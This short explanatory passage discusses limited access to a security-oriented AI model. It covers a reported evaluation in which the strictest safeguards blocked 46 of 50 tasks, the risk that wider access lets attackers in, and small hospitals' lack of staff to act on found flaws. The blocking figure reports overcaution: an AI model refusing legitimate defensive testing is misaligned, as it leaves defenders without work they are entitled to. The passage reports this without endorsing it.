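In one evaluation, safeguards at the lowest of the three levels blocked 46 of 50 tasks, while those at the next level blocked none, according to The Hacker News. That caution makes sense if the tasks resembled attacks, but defenders sometimes have to imitate an attack to test a fix.

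Wider access also raises the chance that an attacker gains access to the model. Suppose each participant independently has a 0.5% chance a year of letting an attacker in. The chance that at least one does so in a year is 22% with 50 participants and 63% with 200. Anthropic can reduce the risk from each participant through vetting and monitoring, but small organizations may find those requirements hardest to meet.

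For many defenders, access to the model isn't the main problem. A small hospital that already takes months to install updates would gain little from a longer list of flaws, because it has nobody to fix them. It would probably gain more from software that updates itself safely, or from a security team shared with other hospitals.
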